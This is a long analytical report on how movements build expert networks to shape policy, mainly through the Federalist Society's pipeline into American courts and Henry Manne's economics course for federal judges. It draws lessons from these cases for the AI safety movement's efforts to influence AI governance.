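# Building long-horizon expert networks to shape how AI is governed

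## What is an expert network, and why do movements build them?

An expert network is a group of recognised experts who share ideas, know one another, and either hold policy-making posts or advise those who do. Movements build such networks so that like-minded specialists are available when a court, agency or legislature has a decision to make. The best-studied case began in April 1982, when a few conservative law students held a weekend symposium on federalism at Yale. They then founded the Federalist Society, a debating society for conservative and libertarian lawyers. Two of the founders, Steven Calabresi and David McIntosh, later worked as special assistants to President Reagan's attorney general, according to the society's own biographies. *How the Federalist Society shaped America's judiciary* (Yale Daily News, 2024) counts six of the nine Supreme Court justices as members or affiliates,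 treating regular attendance or speaking at events as affiliation.

### Why winning elections is not enough

Voters choose presidents and legislators, but specialists draft the statutes, write the regulations that add the details, and argue in court over what both mean. American conservatives learned this after Richard Nixon's sweeping re-election in 1972. Nixon had already appointed four Supreme Court justices, and his aide Patrick Buchanan wrote in a memo that Nixon had "all but recaptured the institution from the Left". Less than three months after that memo, as Citron recounts in *The Successes and Failures of Political Conservatism in Legal Academia and Practice* (2008), the Court decided Roe v. Wade, which recognised a constitutional right to abortion. Many of the liberal legal principles of the previous two decades also survived.

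The political scientist Steven Teles, in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), traces the failure to the state that liberal reformers had built. Social insurance, civil rights and environmental programmes needed trained staff, and universities expanded to produce them. Most of these graduates sympathised with the programmes. Networks of officials, congressional staff, foundations and litigators then widened policy gradually, regardless of which party held the White House. Republicans could still get their way where votes directly influenced decisions, as in tax and defence. Elsewhere, Teles argues, they had so few organisations of their own that many measures they later campaigned against had passed with almost no organised conservative response.

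*Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* (2009), by the legal scholar Ilya Somin, restates the argument in terms of supply and demand. Voters may want the law to change, but that demand does not produce the advocates, law firms and judges needed to change it. Elections still matter, because a federal judge reaches the bench only if an elected president nominates her. The network has candidates ready for the president to nominate.

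### From recruit to official

An expert pipeline is the series of steps that turns a recruit into an influential official or adviser. Suppose a doctoral student in machine learning starts to worry about where the technology is going. Recruitment may be as simple as a university reading group whose organiser notices that she writes clearly and keeps asking about policy. She then needs training, because she understands how models work but not how a committee amends a bill or an agency issues a rule. A course can teach her this, and will probably also teach her how the movement frames the problem.

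A recruit's first placement is hard to arrange, because a congressional office has a small budget and no particular reason to trust a stranger. A policy fellowship, which is a paid temporary placement that a third party often funds, solves both problems. If the office keeps her on or an agency hires her, she moves up, and at some point she makes the decisions she used to brief others on. Throughout, she stays in contact with the people she trained with, who tell her about vacancies and vouch for her. In time, she does the same for newer recruits.

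Contact with a network can also discourage members from abandoning its views. In *Understanding Federalist Society Network Influence* (2015), Amanda Hollis-Brusky asked Calabresi whether a conservative "counter-elite" of professors, journalists and think tanks helped keep conservative justices in check. He said it "absolutely" did, because justices notice criticism from people whose respect they want. Calabresi is hardly neutral, but his explanation is plausible. It matters for any movement whose recruits will spend their careers among people who do not share its views.

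### Courts, government offices and think tanks

A movement that wants to produce judges has to build a different pipeline from one that wants to produce Senate aides. The table describes the American pipelines.

| Destination | Way in | Usual stay | What people there decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | The president nominates and the Senate confirms | For life, if the judge wishes | What statutes and the Constitution mean, in cases that others bring |
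| Agencies | Civil servants apply; the administration picks political appointees | A career for civil servants; appointees usually leave with the president | Rules, enforcement, purchasing |
| Legislative offices | A member or committee hires directly, or hosts a fellow | Often a few years; the job can vanish at an election | Formally nothing, though staff draft bills and advise on votes |
| Think tanks | The organisation hires, often on a grant | As long as the money lasts | Formally nothing; they supply proposals, and jobs between spells in government |

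Supreme Court justices now serve about 25 years on average, as Komatsu and Collins note in *The consistency of Federalist Society-affiliated U.S. supreme court justices* (2025), so a single appointment can outlast several presidents. But judges have to wait for a suitable case and then justify their decision in writing to other lawyers. Hollis-Brusky emphasizes this requirement to give reasons. Because of it, a network that wants to influence the courts needs scholars to develop arguments and litigators to bring them, as well as sympathetic judges.

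An agency official or a legislative aide can sometimes act within months of arriving, but a successor can undo the work just as fast. Think tanks have no formal power, but they are useful partly because a party out of office can keep its specialists employed there.

A mature network has members in all of these. Hollis-Brusky sorted the speakers at the Federalist Society's national meetings from 1982 to 2011 by occupation. Academics made up 37 percent. Federal judges, private lawyers, and people from think tanks or interest groups each made up 13 percent, and 10 percent came from the executive branch. Only 2 percent came from Congress, which suggests that a network's choice of destination strongly affects who belongs to it.

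### How scholars explain expert influence

Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* gave the field its main term, "epistemic community". The term describes a network of professionals whose recognised expertise gives them an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

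In Haas's account, such a group begins to gain influence when governments face uncertainty. A government in the 1980s could not see what was happening to the ozone layer, and its usual political instincts were no help with refrigerant gases, so officials turned to atmospheric scientists. The scientists' interpretation included a view of what mattered and which remedies were worth considering. Where members of the group took posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view could persist after the original alarm faded.

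By then, governments had been growing more dependent on specialists for decades. Haas reports that the American federal government's scientific and technical staff rose from about 124,000 in 1954 to 238,000 in 1983. He cautions that expert agreement carried less weight where powerful states or parties had strong interests of their own, and that a community's consensus need not be true.

Most later research applied the idea to groups of scientists, a narrowing that Cross criticises in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013). Haas held that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. Real scientists may not always meet this ideal, but it at least makes sense for chemistry. The idea fits lawyers badly because no experiment can refute a reading of the Constitution.

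Hollis-Brusky therefore proposed a variant, the political epistemic network. It too consists of connected experts with shared beliefs and a common project, but its members share a vision of how society should be arranged and an interpretation of contested political texts. For the Federalist Society, that interpretation is originalism, the doctrine that judges should read the Constitution as people understood it when it was adopted. Originalism came up 31 times in her interviews with just over 40 key figures, more than any other principle.

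A political epistemic network differs in two other ways. It treats its beliefs partly as tools and will change them if that serves its goals. It also deliberately gives its members credentials and moves them into positions of power, because a legal argument gains authority from the standing of the people who make it. She quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin on how influential backers can move a legal claim from "positively loony" to "positively thinkable".

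Her definition of influence is correspondingly broad. It covers the ways a network shapes the content and direction of decisions, even if the network didn't change anyone's vote. This probably reflects how ideas spread, but it makes it harder to say what a network with no influence would look like.

In *The Rights Revolution* (1998), Charles Epp asked what has to exist outside a court before the court will change. In the mid-1930s, fewer than a tenth of the US Supreme Court's decisions concerned individual rights other than property rights. By the late 1960s, almost 70 percent concerned individual rights. Most accounts attributed the increase to bold judges, the constitutional text or a change in popular attitudes. Epp compared the United States with India, Britain and Canada, and noticed that British courts were also paying more attention to rights, although Britain had conservative judges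 and no constitutional bill of rights.

He instead emphasised what he called the support structure: advocacy organisations, willing lawyers, and money. Litigation is slow and expensive and changes the law in small steps, so the side that can afford to keep returning to court has a great advantage. For most of American history that side was business. Epp later replied to other political scientists working on the same question in *The Support Structure as a Necessary Condition for Sustained Judicial Attention* (2011), arguing that a support structure is necessary for sustained attention to rights, which is a more modest claim than saying it is sufficient.

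### Neither a lobby nor a mass movement

Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups by the beliefs their members share. People in an interest group or a social movement want the same thing but may disagree about what causes the problem. Members of a profession share methods but may want quite different things. Economists are a profession, for example, while Keynesian economists with a common programme could be an epistemic community. In the politics of whaling, the whale scientists were the epistemic community, the industry's managers were an interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition.

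A lobby presses officials from outside for a particular decision. The Federalist Society as an organisation does not lobby Congress, back candidates or file briefs, though its members do all three. A mass movement relies on numbers and acts in public. Charles Tilly's definition, quoted in *Law Litigation and the Politics of Social Movements*, describes people who make visible demands on behalf of a constituency that lacks formal representation, and who back those demands with demonstrations. An expert network needs few people, and much of its work attracts no attention.

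The boundaries are unclear in practice. Calabresi told the Yale Daily News that the Society "plays no role at all in judicial nominations and never has". Yet Leonard Leo, for years one of its senior executives, took leave to help Republican presidents choose judges. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, accuses Leo of using the Society's name as a cover. Both descriptions can be accurate if one is about the organisation and the other is about the network of people around it.

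### The AI safety movement

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, advocates, officials and donors who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as a loss of human control over it or its use to build weapons of mass destruction. They disagree on policy, and some want to halt the AI development that others work on. Much of the movement's early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and also supports causes such as global health. The largest funder covered in this report is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

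AI fits Haas's account of why officials seek advice. The technology is new and hard to understand, and the people who understand it best mostly work for the companies that governments might regulate. They also earn far more than civil servants. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cited pay of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for specialists with little or no industry experience. So governments rely on outside experts. By Belfield's count, AI researchers and campaigners had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies, and the European Commission had drawn its ethics guidelines from a panel of 52 such experts.

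Belfield considered AI researchers an epistemic community. He meant a much wider group than the safety movement, including employees who protested against military contracts. He belonged to the world he described, as he worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

The safety movement falls between Haas's model and Hollis-Brusky's. Researchers can test many of its claims about how AI systems behave, but its forecasts about systems not yet built are harder to refute. It also deliberately places people in government, much as the legal conservatives did. It has no doctrine as widely shared as originalism, which may make it more open to evidence but also makes it harder to say what its recruits should stay loyal to.

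### Time, money, credibility and fidelity

Of the four tests that apply to any network of this kind, time is the most obvious one for AI. Amy Coney Barrett, the sixth of the affiliated justices, was appointed in 2020, 38 years after the Yale symposium, but many people in AI safety expect the decisive developments within a few years. Belfield already thought in 2020 that the period in which experts could have influence might be shrinking, as the terms of debate became more fixed and the subject more political.

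The test of money is who funds the network and whether the funder's interests distort its judgement. An adviser's credibility depends on whether officials believe the adviser knows something they don't and is giving an honest opinion, even when a donor with strong views pays the adviser's salary.

A network has fidelity if its members still pursue its founding purpose once they have power and new patrons. In June 2025, Donald Trump's first five judicial nominees of his second term all reported belonging to the Federalist Society, while Trump was condemning it for the "bad advice" it had given him on judges (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's First Judicial Nominees Have Federalist Society Ties*, 2025). Those nominees owe something to both the network that formed them and the president who chose them, and the two may not always want the same rulings.

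## How did American legal conservatives build a pipeline into the courts?

American legal conservatives spent most of the 1970s building the wrong organisations. Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* describes how they realised this and what they built instead. Luke Muehlhauser, who summarised the book for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), thought Teles's book might be the most impressive of the more than fifty histories he had read or skimmed. Teles writes mainly about libertarians and economic conservatives, which leaves a large gap. Somin objects that social conservatives, who wanted courts to stop obstructing bans on abortion and pornography, may have had a different experience.

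### The liberal legal network

Teles uses the name "liberal legal network" for the lawyers, law schools and public interest groups that supported the rights revolution and kept defending it after its electoral coalition weakened. The network began with the New Deal, which created a huge demand for government lawyers. Many of them later moved into private firms, law faculties and civil rights organisations, and eventually into the American Bar Association, the profession's national body.

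In Gideon v. Wainwright (1963), the Supreme Court required states to provide lawyers for criminal defendants who could not afford one. This created more jobs in legal aid, a field that tended to attract people on the left. Law schools were growing too, and the number of full-time law professors rose by nearly 250 percent between 1962 and 1977, according to a 2008 review of Teles's book in the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal. The schools were therefore hiring fastest just as the students who would become professors were moving left. They also opened clinics, where students worked for real clients without pay. Large companies could afford more experienced lawyers, so the students worked for legal aid offices, public defenders and liberal campaign groups.

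The Ford Foundation paid for many of these clinics and also funded public interest law firms, non-profit groups that litigate for a cause. When critics attacked this spending, the foundation could ask leaders of the bar to defend the spending. In the 1950s, the bar association had denounced public funding of lawyers for the poor as creeping socialism, but by the late 1960s it was protecting that funding from Republicans.

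### The first conservative law firms

Conservatives first responded by founding their own law firms. In 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer whom Nixon was about to nominate to the Supreme Court, wrote a memo urging the US Chamber of Commerce to fund litigation. He called the judiciary perhaps "the most important instrument for social, economic and political change". Many liberals have treated the memo as the movement's master plan. Southworth (2025), in *Conservative Legal Advocacy Organizations and Constitutional Change in the Roberts Court*, gives it some credit for persuading businesses to pay. Teles (2009), in *Response*, a reply to commentators on his book, says that the memo was not a blueprint for much of anything and that the approach it recommended failed.

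The first of the new firms, the Pacific Legal Foundation, opened in California in 1973, when Ronald Reagan was governor. In an account on the Atlantic Legal Foundation's website, Reagan's aide Edwin Meese recalled that federally funded lawyers were fighting Reagan's welfare reforms and that nobody was representing the taxpayer in court. Similar firms followed in Denver and elsewhere, each covering its own region.

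Organising law firms by region turned out badly. A firm that covered a territory instead of a subject had little chance to develop specialists, and the important decisions had moved to Washington. These firms also depended on local businessmen, who favoured free markets until their own privileges were at stake. When the Mountain States Legal Foundation challenged a government-created monopoly, its most important funder, Joe Coors, quit the board.

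The firms mostly wrote amicus briefs, which are arguments an outsider submits in someone else's case. Such briefs are easy to count, but a firm that files one doesn't choose the client or the facts. The firms slowed liberal advances in many cases but had no worked-out agenda of their own.

Their founders believed they were learning from liberals. They concluded that judges were hearing only one side, so supplying the other would restore the balance. Teles thinks they misread what had made the liberal groups effective.

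### The Horowitz Report

In 1980 Michael Horowitz, a lawyer and former liberal Democrat, explained the failure in a report for the Sarah Scaife Foundation. The report circulated widely among conservative donors. *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* (Daley, 2024) argues that it did more than Powell's memo to put conservatives on a successful path. The timing supports this, since donors changed what they funded after reading the report.

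Horowitz's first complaint was about conservatives' moral reputation. Law students who wanted to do good saw only one side to join, so conservatives had to show that one could be "caring, moral, intellectual" while rejecting the left's views. Conservative firms could not do this while they looked like spokesmen for business. Horowitz therefore wanted donors to give up control of the firms' agendas and the firms to find clients other than large corporations.

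Horowitz also wanted the movement to divide its work by issue and function instead of by region, and to base most of it near Washington. He argued that it should compete with liberals in universities, because corporations were the wrong place to win an argument about ideas. This would take a long time, and donors would have to stop rewarding activities that were easy to measure but achieved little, such as filing amicus briefs.

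Southworth cites two other passages from the unpublished report. One attributes the success of many liberal firms chiefly to the "very brilliance" of their directors and staff. The other is a complaint that the conservative movement had no say in how presidents selected judges.

Conservative foundations gradually withdrew money from the activities Horowitz had criticised. By the 1990s they were supporting the Federalist Society and a second generation of law firms. Teles credits the foundations with unusual honesty, because Horowitz's report condemned almost everything conservatives had built in the law. He also notes that the improvement came from new organisations and the old ones changed much later, if at all.

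The Institute for Justice was one of two new firms that became especially successful. Clint Bolick and William Mellor founded it in 1991, after both had become disillusioned with first-generation firms and left them. It represented African-American hairdressers and taxi drivers against government regulations that restricted their work. In Kelo v. City of New London (2005), it defended homeowners whose property a city wanted for private redevelopment. It lost in the Supreme Court, but much of the public took its side, and even the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had filed a brief in support.

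The Center for Individual Rights, founded in 1989, cared less about publicity but insisted on trying its own cases. In 1995 it persuaded the Supreme Court that a public university could not discriminate against religious groups when distributing student funds.

According to Teles, none of the first-generation firms came close to these two in winning important precedents, although donors had spent millions on them. The newer firms had a somewhat easier task, because the Court they faced in the 1990s was more conservative. Somin adds that after big victories, pro-market lawyers often failed to bring the follow-up cases that make lower courts and officials apply a new precedent.

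### How the Federalist Society works

The Federalist Society did what Horowitz had recommended for universities, although students started it. From the beginning, the organisers looked beyond Yale and invited opponents. Robert Bork gave the keynote address at the 1982 symposium, and Antonin Scalia, who would join the Supreme Court four years later, also spoke. Stephen Breyer, later a liberal justice, had agreed to take part but cancelled after a death in his family. The John M. Olin Foundation helped pay for about seventy out-of-town students to travel there, according to Cady's *The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism* (2016).

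Teles identifies four functions of the Federalist Society, including recruiting conservative students by giving them a group they can identify with. It also trains them through frequent debates, which teach them the ideas and make them more confident, and through running chapters, which gives them leadership experience. The Society makes conservative legal ideas respectable by developing them systematically and presenting them to the rest of the profession, as when a liberal professor agrees to debate originalism and so treats it as worth answering.

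The fourth function, which Teles thinks may be the most important, is to create personal ties. People starting a law firm or staffing a government office need to know who is competent and who shares the cause. Without the Society, each of them would have had to find out separately, and Teles thinks some projects would not have been worth the trouble.

Teles calls the Society's refusal to lobby or endorse anyone "boundary maintenance" and considers it a key decision by the early leaders. Confirmation Tales' *The Federalist Society Continues Its Great Success* (2025) makes the same case from the perspective of an insider who has spoken at more than 200 of the Society's events. The 2024 convention had about thirty panels and debates, and many of the speakers were liberals.

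Neutrality keeps the Society's factions together. Libertarians and social conservatives want different things from judges, and even people who agree about the law can disagree about a candidate. Members divided bitterly in 2005 over George W. Bush's nomination of his White House counsel, Harriet Miers, to the Supreme Court. An official endorsement could have split the organisation. Neutrality also lets sitting judges attend meetings without joining a campaign.

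The route to the bench starts at a student chapter. A first-year student goes to a lunchtime debate and meets older members, one of whom may later recommend her to a judge for a clerkship. Clerks research cases and draft opinions, usually for a year, and legal employers value the experience highly. She might then join the Justice Department or a state solicitor general's office. By the time a Republican president looks for judges, she has a record that his advisers can examine and friends who can vouch for her.

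Members of the Society soon found opportunities in the Reagan administration, where officials wanted committed conservatives and used membership to help identify them. Horowitz, by then legal counsel at the White House budget office, helped young members get jobs in government, law firms and universities. John Roberts and Samuel Alito both began their rise in Reagan's Justice Department. Balkin (2009), in *What Teles Can Tell Us About Constitutional Change*, estimates from their appointments to the Supreme Court that it takes about 25 years to "grow" a justice.

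### The Olin Fellows and law teaching

Conservatives found it harder to become law professors, except in law and economics. That field owed much to the legal scholar Henry Manne, who raised money for conferences, a specialised law school, and seminars for professors and judges. He also ran a fellowship that helped economics students get law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts.

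Law and economics spread partly because it gave scholars a lot to write about. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, joked that he got tenure by telling bankruptcy lawyers that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow". But many people in the field were not conservatives, and the Claremont Review of Books observed that law and economics was both the most successful part of the conservative legal movement and the least reliably conservative.

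In 1996 James Piereson, who ran the Olin Foundation, asked the Society's president, Eugene Meyer, how to change the ideological balance of law faculties. Meyer knew that candidates needed published articles, which practising lawyers had no time to write. He also believed that the left controlled the existing fellowships. In 1997 the two organisations began their own fellowship programme. It was separate from Manne's, though members of both were called Olin Fellows. By 2016 it paid $60,000 for a year at a leading law school, with no teaching duties.

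Cady followed the fifty people who held the fellowship from 1997 to 2011. Two taught abroad, and 32 of the other 48 had obtained a tenured or tenure-track post at an American law school. Only about 12 percent of all applicants in the national hiring process succeeded between 1991 and 2007.

Most of this gap probably reflects who the fellows were. Twelve of the fifty had been Supreme Court clerks, and 34 had degrees from five law schools. Teles had already remarked that it would be surprising if such people failed to find teaching jobs. The fellows who spoke to Cady all thought the programme had helped, and one called it a "but-for cause" of his position. They may well be right that the time to write helped, but nobody has compared them with equally qualified applicants who did not receive the fellowship. Many of Cady's findings are unflattering, though she published them in a conservative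 law review that the Olin Foundation had once supported.

The programme did less well at its specific aims. It was meant to bring conservatives into fields such as constitutional law, but fellows who specialised in law and economics were more likely to find posts (11 of 13) than the rest (about three in five). Cady's table lists only six fellows teaching at the fourteen highest-ranked schools, though her text says five. Another seven were at George Mason and Notre Dame, which already leaned conservative. Most fellows did not promote conservative views in class, and some without tenure hid their views.

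Placement figures also leave out some of the programme's effects. Carrie Severino, a fellow in 2008, counts as a failure because she never became a professor, but she became chief counsel of the Judicial Crisis Network, which campaigns over judicial appointments. Amy Coney Barrett, a fellow in 2001, appears in Cady's table as a professor at Notre Dame, but four years after Cady's article she was on the Supreme Court.

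### Supplying judges with arguments

Hollis-Brusky argues that the network continues to influence judges after they are appointed, first by supplying them with arguments. *How the Federalist Society Conquered the American Legal System* (Shamshiri, Hamam and Liroff, 2024) includes two examples from her. Many Americans already believed that the Constitution protected an individual right to own guns, so the network's lawyers had to find historical authority for that view. On campaign finance, however, a bipartisan consensus favoured regulation, and the network had to develop arguments that initially seemed eccentric.

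Southworth traces the campaign finance arguments over four decades, drawing on interviews with 52 lawyers from both sides. In the early 1970s, the Yale professor Ralph Winter and his student John Bolton wrote pamphlets for a conservative think tank arguing that limits on political spending violated free speech. Lawyers used this argument in Buckley v. Valeo (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent campaign spending but kept limits on contributions.

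Two years later a bank challenged a Massachusetts law that restricted corporate spending on ballot measures. The Chamber of Commerce and three of the new regional law firms filed amicus briefs arguing that such laws also harmed the people who would have heard the companies' views. Powell, by then a justice, used that reasoning in a 5–4 decision for the bank, so the regional firms' briefs were sometimes more useful than Horowitz thought.

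In 1990 the Court upheld a ban on companies using their general funds to support candidates. Scalia and Anthony Kennedy wrote angry dissents, and the movement's lawyers learned from them what might persuade a future majority. Specialised groups then looked for appealing plaintiffs and presented regulation as censorship. They developed arguments together in one of the Federalist Society's practice groups and got some support from labour groups and the American Civil Liberties Union.

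In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Court overruled the 1990 decision and allowed companies and unions to spend unlimited sums on federal elections. Words such as "censor", "ban" and "silence" appeared ninety times in Kennedy's majority opinion and Scalia's concurrence, compared with a handful of times in Buckley. Originalism contributed little; Bork himself had written in 1971 that the framers seemed to have no coherent theory of free speech.

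Several of Southworth's interviewees acknowledged the left's influence. The founder of one libertarian group said that it had "very, very consciously" modelled its patient, case-by-case strategy on the NAACP's legal arm. A 1963 ruling that protected the NAACP's search for clients also protected conservatives looking for plaintiffs.

### Watching the judges

The network also influences sitting judges in a second way, by serving as an audience. The political scientist Lawrence Baum argues that judges, like other people, want approval from those who matter to them. Conservatives thought this explained why Republican appointees such as Harry Blackmun and David Souter had moved left after reaching Washington. They called it the "Greenhouse effect", after Linda Greenhouse, who reported on the Court for the New York Times. Society members told Hollis-Brusky that they regularly gave justices feedback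 of their own at conferences and barbecues, in letters and in scholarly articles.

This explanation relies heavily on the audience's belief that the justices were paying attention. Recent conservative justices may instead have drifted less because presidents chose them more carefully, from people with long records. Either would produce the same votes, so the votes alone cannot show which explanation is right.

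### Did jobs or ideas attract the members?

The political scientist Henry Farrell accepts that ideas matter but puts more weight on careers. In *Four Theses on the Conservative Legal Movement*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he compares the Federalist Society to Tammany Hall, the political machine that gave jobs to Irish immigrants in nineteenth-century New York. Judges can hire whichever clerks they like, so a young lawyer who wants to clerk for a conservative judge or work in a Republican administration has a strong reason to be active in the Society.

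As evidence, Farrell points to the American Constitution Society, which liberals set up in 2001 as a counterpart to the Federalist Society. It also holds debates but has no comparable control over clerkships, and he calls it "relatively anemic". He thinks it shows what the Federalist Society would be like if it offered only discussion.

Liberal students had less need of such a society, however. Hollis-Brusky points out that liberal lawyers can use many networks, while conservatives have one dominant organisation. The faculty is one of the liberal networks. Cady repeats a story about a Yale professor who wanted more conservative colleagues because liberal professors had trouble finding students internships in Republican administrations. The professor evidently assumed that teachers found jobs for students who shared their politics. The American Constitution Society may be weak because its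 members already have professors to help them.

Patronage is also a poor explanation for why the first members joined. Joining at a prestigious law school in the early 1980s took courage, and the founders could not have known how large the rewards would become. Teles acknowledges that the Society attracted opportunists, but thinks most people came because the meetings were intellectually stimulating.

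That was probably truer in 1982 than it is now. When Hollis-Brusky speaks at law schools, she often hears about students who are unsure whether they are conservative but join in case it helps their careers. The organisation seems to have grown through its ideas, with job prospects now helping to attract members. Farrell suggests having panels, rather than individual judges, choose clerks. This would test how much jobs matter by showing how many lawyers stay active.

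### How much did the network cause?

An estimated 85 percent of the appeals court nominees in Donald Trump's first term had ties to the Federalist Society, according to Shamshiri and colleagues. This is weak evidence of the Society's effect, because once nearly every ambitious conservative lawyer belongs, almost any Republican president will appoint members, including people he would have chosen anyway.

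Balkin and his fellow legal scholar Sanford Levinson had explained constitutional change mainly through appointments. They argued that a party that controls the presidency and Senate for long enough fills the courts with sympathetic judges, who then change the law. Franklin Roosevelt filled eight Supreme Court seats in the six years after 1937, and the Court turned New Deal principles into lasting doctrine. After reading Teles, Balkin kept this theory but accepted that change also requires a supply of candidates and litigators.

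If both are necessary, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the result each produced, but we can still ask what happens when one is missing. Three of Nixon's four justices, all appointed before the network existed, joined the majority in Roe v. Wade. Trump's three first-term appointees all came from a list that the Society's leaders had helped to compile, and all three voted to overrule Roe in 2022. But the network was not the only thing that had changed. Abortion divided the parties much less in the early 1970s, and Nixon was not choosing justices for their views on it.

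The Miers nomination is better evidence, because the president and the Senate stayed the same when Alito replaced her as the nominee. City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business* describes her main qualification as loyalty to Bush. Conservative lawyers had spent thirty years preparing other people for such a vacancy, and they protested until Bush accepted her withdrawal and nominated Alito. The network could thus change which conservative a Republican president chose, but only because he had a seat to fill.

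The campaign finance cases show how much the success of legal arguments depended on the judges. In 2003 a strong team of conservative lawyers challenged a new federal law and lost on most points. After Roberts and Alito joined the Court, the challengers won nearly every case, although many of their arguments were decades old. Southworth calls the justices the most important players and says it is hard to know how much the advocacy groups influenced the doctrine. But she also shows that these groups chose the cases and that some opinions cited their briefs. The groups were also behind the challenges that ended Roe, race-conscious admissions at Harvard, and the rule that courts should generally defer to agencies' interpretations of the law.

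Luck also mattered a great deal. Jimmy Carter had no Supreme Court vacancies to fill in four years, while Trump had three. Senate Republicans had kept one of them open by refusing for most of 2016 to consider Barack Obama's nominee for Scalia's seat. Another opened when Ruth Bader Ginsburg died less than two months before the 2020 election.

In 2008, 26 years after the Federalist Society was founded, Teles judged that conservatives had learned to compete with the liberal legal network but had not displaced it. The Claremont Review of Books predicted that the Society's members would lose influence on the bench if Obama won that year's election. If Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, scholars might now cite the same network as an example of why good organisation is not enough.

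### By-products and bad copies

Teles argues that the network's most useful results, such as the contacts and the knowledge of who could be trusted with which job, were by-products. Professors and judges went to Manne's seminars because they found them stimulating, and lawyers went to Federalist Society meetings for much the same reason. The events produced a network because they "were not aimed directly at these goals". An organisation that holds debates only to place people in government may fail to attract good debaters or people worth placing.

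Teles warns that the most serious mistake would be to make "carbon copies" of the conservative organisations. The Federalist Society suited conservatives because their law students were isolated in institutions run by their opponents, and a movement with a different weakness would need something else.

Liberals ignored this in the early 2000s, when they built several organisations on a mistaken idea of how conservatives had succeeded. Teles blames what he calls the "myth of diabolical competence", the belief that conservatives had unlimited money, a detailed plan and no internal quarrels. He thinks people may learn more from conservatives' mistakes than from their successes. Similarly, the historian Rick Perlstein wrote in Crooked Timber's *Teles Seminar* that readers treated his book on Barry Goldwater's campaign as a universal blueprint and rang him for advice on building a progressive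 equivalent.

Muehlhauser also wanted lessons to apply elsewhere, and he chose his case studies partly because they resembled the small field of research on risks from advanced AI, which Open Philanthropy had begun to fund. He quoted Teles's warning at length, but his own main conclusion, drawn from many fields, was more encouraging. He found that obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences and new research centres, often work. But the conservative law firms of the 1970s had also used an obvious method, and their donors took most of a decade to find out why it was failing.

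## Does training officials change what they decide?

A pipeline into the courts takes decades to produce senior judges. The law and economics scholar Henry Manne tried a faster route, teaching economics to sitting judges from 1976. Federal judges publish their reasons and can stay in office for life, so researchers can compare their decisions before and after the course. Ash, Chen and Naidu did so in *Ideas Have Consequences* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2026) and concluded that graduates of the course used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. The course probably changed some decisions, but the size of the change is much less certain.

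### The Manne programme

The Economics Institute for Federal Judges was the main programme of the Law and Economics Center, which opened at the University of Miami in 1974 and is now at George Mason University. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) describe its history in the long manuscript that preceded their article. The course ran until 1998, usually once or twice a year. It lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. A New York Times reporter found 19 judges in class six days a week, starting at nine in the morning and sometimes finishing at ten at night or later. The Center paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges to bring their families.

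The judges studied prices, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and some statistics. Much of this gave them a new way to reach decisions they already had to make. To judge whether a company was negligent, for example, an economist compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. If a $1,000 guard rail would have removed a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 injury, the company should have bought it, because the expected loss was $5,000. Similarly, a penalty deters people if its severity, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, outweighs what they expect to gain from a crime. This is an argument for harsher punishment where police catch few offenders.

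The teaching was less balanced than the list of teachers, which included Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of free markets, and Paul Samuelson, who leaned left. Henry Butler, a former director, recalled that Samuelson usually talked about personal investing. Another lecturer, Orley Ashenfelter, explained how to predict wine quality from the weather and then held a tasting. George Priest, a Yale law professor who often taught on the course, wrote that Manne kept liberals to harmless subjects: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous."

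Many liberal judges valued the course anyway. Robert Carter, a trial judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy" but said they had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who attended two of Manne's seminars, thanked him for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

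Large companies provided much of the funding. The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* cites a 1980 Washington Post report that the Center had 105 corporate donors, including Exxon, Ford and U.S. Steel. These companies regularly had cases in the federal courts. Most of the judges the Post quoted said they hadn't known about the sponsorship and that it would not affect their decisions. Manne recalled writing to eleven major corporations to ask for $10,000 each, stressing what the course could do for antitrust law, and said that all eleven paid.

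Manne invited every federal judge to apply and accepted them in the order they applied. According to Butler, he wanted to avoid suspicion that he was recruiting judges whom particular donors had targeted. From 1977 until the late 1980s, the course had more applicants than places. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended, including many Democratic appointees.

### How the comparison works

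In their main analysis, Ash and colleagues compared graduates only with one another, using difference-in-differences. Including judges who never attended would have been misleading, because Republican appointees were a little more likely to attend and future graduates already used more economic language than colleagues who never went.

Suppose two judges sit on the same appeals court, and one takes the course in 1979 and the other in 1986. Between 1978 and 1981, the first judge's rate of voting against regulators rises by 20 percentage points and the second judge's by 5. Something that affected the whole court, such as a change in the law, probably explains the 5 points. The method attributes the other 15 to the course.

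This comparison works only if the two judges would have changed at the same pace without the course. If the first judge went in 1979 because she was losing patience with regulators, her votes would have changed anyway. First-come admission makes this less likely, because judges who applied late had to wait for a later session, so the year they attended depended partly on luck. The appointing president's party did not predict when a judge attended, although older judges tended to go earlier.

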